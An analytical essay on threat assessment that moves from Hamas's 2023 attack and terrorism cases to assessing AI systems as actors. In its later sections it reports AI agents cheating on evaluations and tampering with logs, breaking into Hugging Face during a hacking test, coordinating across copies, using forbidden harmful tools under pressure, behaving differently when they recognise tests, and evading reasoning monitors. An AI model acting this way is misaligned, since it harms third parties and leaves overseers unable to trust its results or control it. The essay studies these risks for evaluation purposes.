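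**Hamas, 2023.** On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The Israeli army's inquiries, published in February 2025, found that it had for years believed Hamas was deterred and preferred governing Gaza to fighting a large war. Its planners had imagined, at worst, a ground attack from up to eight points on the border, but Hamas used more than 60. Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, reported in March 2025 that it had obtained versions of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and 2022 but had not treated them as a serious threat.

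The misjudgements of intent and capability supported each other. If Hamas didn't want a war, then its plan was only boasting. If it couldn't carry out the plan, there was little need to ask whether it wanted to. (Both organisations were investigating themselves, and the army's inquiries did not cover decisions by the government.)

The night before the attack, Hamas fighters activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. Officials noticed, but similar signs had appeared before without an attack. Bayes' rule shows how much a mistaken view of intent can weaken such a warning. Suppose these signs would appear on 90% of nights before an attack and on three ordinary nights a year:

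| Chance of an attack tomorrow, before the signs | After the signs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000, because Hamas seems deterred | about 0.1% |
| 1 in 2,000, because nobody is sure | about 5% |

An officer who thinks an attack has a 5% chance of happening can correctly call it unlikely. But if the attack would kill 1,200 people, that chance means about 60 expected deaths, which is easily enough to justify alerting the border units. At 0.1%, the expected toll is about one death, and he may decide not to alert them.

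Israel had already tried to remedy this kind of overconfidence. After the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in 1973, its military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing view, and that unit still existed in 2023.

These cases make threat assessment look less reliable than it is, because governments hold inquiries into disasters but seldom into years without one. The cases show how an assessment can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

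### Why Singer's two factors suit states better

In Singer's day, analysts generally knew who the enemy was. The Soviet Union had a government, borders, and armed forces that a satellite could photograph. Vandepeer argues that Singer's formula assumes the enemy is already known. An analyst can't multiply the capability and intent of a group she has never heard of, and even after she finds a group, she may not be able to tell who belongs to it.

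Before the attacks of September 11, the Bali bombings of 2002 and the London bombings of 2005, the attackers lived ordinary lives and were careful with their phones. This made both their intentions and their capabilities hard to see. Ten men with guns, grenades and bombs killed 174 people in Mumbai in 2008, and a group of ten men doesn't stand out. The Provisional IRA learned to make some of its weapons just before using them, so its stockpile became a poor measure of what it could do. The size of a group can also be hard to judge. The director of the FBI could only estimate that al-Qaeda had between 10,000 and 25,000 veterans.

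The formula can correctly rate an actor as dangerous without showing where it will attack. An American inquiry concluded that intelligence agencies had repeatedly warned before September 11 that al-Qaeda had both the capability and the intention to attack Americans. An Australian inquiry reached a similar conclusion about warnings of terrorism in Indonesia before the Bali bombings. But nobody could tell from these warnings which flights to watch or which nightclubs to close. The Australian committee thought the agencies should have started from the possible victims and assessed Bali separately, because it was full of Western tourists and the terrorists were known to want easy targets.

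Vandepeer found that some analysts considered factors outside the formula. Australian analysts considered factors such as the war in Afghanistan and Australia's growing profile as an American ally. British analysts allowed for groups they didn't know about. They lowered the national threat level before the London bombings, but a later inquiry judged that even the lower level was perhaps higher than the intelligence on known groups justified.

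Some approaches start from the target's weaknesses, or from the surroundings in which both attackers and victims live. Others add opportunity as a third factor alongside capability and intent. In *Terörizm Kaynaklı Tehditlerde İstihbarat Kurumlarının Tehdit Değerlendirmesi*, a Turkish article on how intelligence agencies assess terrorism, Övet (2020) asks how many factors are enough, and when adding another makes the model less useful. Övet concludes that capability and intent remain the main factors, and that new ones won't help an analyst who hasn't identified the threat.

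That seems right, and it limits what the critics have shown. Vandepeer chose three attacks that succeeded and didn't examine plots that agencies stopped, perhaps by watching people with the means and the wish to kill. Nobody knows whether the broader approaches would have done better in his three cases. The contrast with states is also weaker than it looks. The Soviet Union was easy to find, but American officials never agreed about what it wanted, and analysts overrated the Russian army in 2022 even though they could photograph it.

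### What carries over to catastrophic risk

The design basis threat carries over best when a catastrophe requires something that is kept in a particular place and can be guarded, such as nuclear material, dangerous pathogens or the weights of a powerful AI model. A laboratory can prepare for an insider with ten accomplices without knowing who they would be or why they would come. RAND's five categories of attacker already serve this purpose for AI companies, which can choose a category and test whether their security would stop attackers in it. The approach is of little use against people who can make what they need at home, because there is no site to protect, and it is less useful once a secret has leaked.

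The nuclear rule about capable actors with no obvious motive is useful beyond nuclear plants. Under that rule, Israel's planners would have had to be very sure of their view of Hamas before ignoring an attack plan they already had. But no country can prepare for everything its neighbours could do. The IAEA deals with this problem by setting a threshold above which the government takes over from the operator. No higher authority can take over when the danger is to the whole world, so someone has to decide which capable actors to trust.

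Cybersecurity's methods depend on repeated events and quick feedback, which aren't available for a catastrophe that has never happened. Analysts can still count the smaller events that would have to come first. Vandepeer notes that by 2009 the IAEA had recorded more than 1,300 cases since 1993 in which nuclear or radioactive material was smuggled, stolen, lost or otherwise mishandled. Such a count can show whether guards are improving. To estimate the chance of a nuclear explosion, an analyst must also use expert judgement to estimate how many of the thieves wanted a weapon and could have built one.

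Almost all of the bioterrorism review applies here, because its main criticism doesn't depend on how often attacks happen. Anyone planning to spend money on defences should work out how the attacker would respond to them. Checking the answer is harder. A government can hire people to play the attacker, as nuclear regulators do, but a hired team gives good evidence about whether a fence can be climbed and much poorer evidence about which fence a fanatic would choose.

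Intelligence warning requires an actor to watch. It may work for a known cult that starts recruiting scientists, but it will probably miss a man who has told nobody about his plans. It also requires enough time between the warning and the attack to respond.

Reviews also have to keep up with changes in the actors. An interval of 12 to 18 months may suit threats that change as slowly as the supply of stolen plutonium. The jump in the number of browser exploits that Anthropic's models could write showed that AI can change faster. The IAEA's guidance prepares for such surprises by having states agree in advance on higher alert levels, each with its own extra security measures, so that operators can act before the threat assessment is revised.

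## Assessing an AI system as the actor

An AI system can cause harm because somebody misuses it or because it does something nobody asked for. When OpenAI planned safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it treated criminal use of the model and unauthorised action by the model as separate problems. In the second case the model is the actor, so an assessor has to examine its capabilities, its preferences and whether it would act.

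According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the research organisation METR, which tests AI models, assessed AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) inside four leading companies. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running small operations without permission, but not the means to make those operations robust against people trying to shut them down.

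### What it can do

A capability evaluation gives a model tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, and counts how many it completes. The count can be too low if testers stop too early. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The UK AI Security Institute found that letting agents use more computation changes both their measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve.

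A model might also do badly on purpose, for example if a high score would bring restrictions. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it had another AI review the model's written reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The same review detected many cases of cheating, which makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

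### Whether it has preferences

A language model learns to predict text, and its developer then trains it to be helpful, so it isn't obvious that it wants anything. Asking it doesn't settle this, because it can give a plausible answer either way. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for consistency across thousands of choices.

They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two events at a time and made them answer "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times. Then they gave each event x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible:

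P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. Suppose the kayak is worth 1 unit more than $10, $10 is worth 1 unit more than a job as a fry cook, and the square root is 1 for every pair. The model should then choose the kayak over the $10 84% of the time and the kayak over the job 98% of the time, even if nobody has asked it to compare the kayak and the job. Such predictions would fail if the model's answers were arbitrary.

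The predictions got better as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would form cycles 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but many of their answers still didn't match the prediction.

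The result of this method that drew the most attention was that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested whether the forced choice was responsible. GPT-4o consistently valued lives in different countries equally when it answered on a scale with a neutral midpoint, but it ranked the countries on a scale without the midpoint.

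Mazeika and colleagues partly address the concern that forcing a model to choose can create a preference it didn't have. They found that a model with no preference tends to pick the same letter whichever event is listed first, so averaging over both orders records 50–50.

But their method can make a slight preference look enormous. To calculate exchange rates, they fitted the utility of N lives with a curve, a × ln(N) + b. If a were 0.2 for both countries, saving ten times as many people would add only 0.46 to the utility. A model that chose one Japanese life over one American life 68% of the time would have a gap of 0.46 between them (again taking the square root as 1), and would therefore appear to trade ten Americans for one Japanese. I.e. a leaning of about two to one becomes an exchange rate of ten to one. (The value of a is invented.)

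The neutral answers are hard to interpret too. Developers train models to treat people equally, so GPT-4o may choose the midpoint because it is the acceptable answer, as a politician would. To find out which answers matter, researchers have to test which ones predict the model's behavior.

So far, the preferences measured in AI models often don't predict how the models behave. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models and correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting, yet it reported that outcomes the models preferred failed to work as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from ten standard economic tests and found that these did not consistently account for how the models played strategic games.

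*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) gave choices consequences by making 20 models perform the tasks they picked. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing lists, and avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. None of them sounds like a motive for causing a catastrophe, but a model that avoids giving bad news would be a poor choice for safety-critical work such as monitoring a reactor.

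It's harder to measure how much a model would give up to get what it prefers. When a person does a boring task for the chance to hurt someone, the boredom is a sacrifice. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) offered Anthropic's Claude models rooms containing letters on different themes, with rewards and costs in coins. The models responded differently from one another, which suggests that the letters mattered to at least some of them. But as the paper acknowledges, nobody knows what a coin is worth to a model.

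### What it tends to do

A propensity evaluation skips the question of what a model wants and counts how often it does something harmful when it can. The difficulty is that a model may behave well only because it lacks the skill to behave badly. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, dealt with this by handing the model a simulated dangerous ability. Their 5,874 tasks cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and AI systems that copy themselves or gather resources. Each works like this:

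1. The model gets an ordinary work task and two tools that can complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain what damage it would do.
2. The safe tool always returns an error, and the model learns that the error is not its fault.
3. The model receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. Depending on the task, these might concern a deadline, lost revenue, a threat to replace the model, or weaker supervision.
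4. The run ends when the model uses the harmful tool or the messages run out. The model's score is the share of runs in which it used the harmful tool.

These are the scores for five of the 12 models, and the average for all of them:

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
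| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash look equally safe without pressure, but under pressure one misbehaves six times as often as the other. The last column suggests that some models were reacting to alarming words in the tool's name, since its description and the warnings about it stayed the same. When asked whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models correctly answered no in more than 99% of cases.

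Some of the increase may come from having more chances to use the harmful tool. A run under full pressure has 13 stages, counting the one before the first message. If GPT-4o had the same 4.7% chance of using the tool at every stage, it would reach 46.5% by the end even if pressure had no effect, and its actual score was 46.1%. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.0 Flash would reach only 39%, so extra chances alone cannot explain its actual score of 77.8%. Equally long runs with neutral messages would help separate the effect of pressure from the effect of extra chances.

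Sehwag and colleagues also compared the scores with a popular ranking of general ability and found a correlation of only about 0.10. They conclude that capability and propensity are largely separate. That may be right, but with only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a fairly strong relationship in either direction is possible. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced most of them with more capable ones.

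### Attacks without a hostile aim

PropensityBench assumes that the model is not malicious. The model has a job to finish, and only the harmful tool works. Something similar happened outside a simulation in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's early explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, then investigated. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that in August METR judged the main motive was to understand how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026) recounts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat throughout the test. They then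 spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

An assessor who had searched these agents for hostile preferences would probably have found none. A wish to do well on a test, like a company's wish for profit, is an indirect and very common kind of risk-conducive preference. Mazeika and colleagues had found that more capable models generally place less value on coercive power, but an agent that doesn't value power can still break into a company if it gives too little weight to the harm it does while pursuing another goal.

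An AI system's willingness to break rules may be more useful to study than its final goals. An assessor can block the permitted way of doing a task and see whether the system stops, asks for help or breaks a rule. She should still look for hostile aims, since one attack with a narrow motive doesn't show that every system lacks them.

The agents' exact motive also affects the remedy. Testers could keep the solutions somewhere safer if the agents wanted those, but agents that wanted to understand the scorer would still have a reason to attack. METR has asked companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them. METR's own finding could change, because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

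### Easier and harder than judging people

Testers can routinely put a model in the same situation 10,000 times with no memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with a person. If the model never misbehaves in 10,000 independent runs, they can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 3 times in 10,000 in that situation. They can also change a single detail, such as the name of a tool, and measure the effect. This is much better evidence than a psychiatrist or an intelligence analyst normally gets.

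Assessing a model requires better evidence than assessing a person, because a model does far more work than any person. An employer would hire someone with a 1 in 10,000 chance of abusing his access on a given task. If a model with the same propensity did ten million such tasks a year, it would abuse its access about 1,000 times.

Copies of an AI system may act together. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. Testing a single agent would not have revealed how they behaved as a group.

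A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time in the other tests and in real use. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2 × 5% = 1%, a fifth of the rate in real use. They could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but its output doesn't always show this. Tests can also overestimate the danger, because a model may attack targets it takes to be imaginary more readily than real ones.

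Reading the model's reasoning helps with this problem, as METR's review of GPT-5 showed. But OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade this monitoring under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where they were instructed to try.

Finally, an assessment can go out of date when the company releases its next model. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. An official who relied on a test of Sol would have underestimated Astra's rate in this setting by a factor of more than four.

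### From the test to ordinary use

Many people would object that a figure such as 29.2% is weak evidence of how the public version of a model will behave. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports an incident at AISI itself in July 2026, in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking exercise. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found this "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters. It was also unclear whether the model knew that the people were real.

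AISI agrees with some of this. It asked readers to interpret the incident with caution and stressed that the systems it tested were not commercially available in that form. But it also thought the incident showed a trend that needed immediate attention, according to SecurityBrief UK.

In its own tests, OpenAI found the opposite, with Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one large simulation, Astra received 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, or about 6 and 13 flags per 10,000 tasks.

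Both sets of results can be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. Suppose that a share s of real tasks resembles AISI's simulation and the rest resemble OpenAI's, and that each flag counts as one bad act. Astra would then misbehave more often than Sol overall if:

0.292s + 0.00063(1 − s) > 0.063s + 0.00135(1 − s)

This is true when s is more than about 1 in 320. If only one task in 1,000 resembled AISI's simulation, Astra would be the safer model. The calculation ignores the filters and treats a serious flag and a supply-chain attack as equally bad. To apply a measured propensity to ordinary use, an assessor therefore has to estimate how often the dangerous situation arises there. The company can best estimate this because it can sample its own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model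 is reliable in other settings.

The objection that test conditions are artificial is weaker when the danger comes from the testing itself. For example, agents taking a test broke into Hugging Face, a real company. Developers and government institutes run their most capable models with safeguards switched off, sometimes long before the public can use them. An estimate of how dangerous such a model is has to count those runs among its opportunities to do harm.
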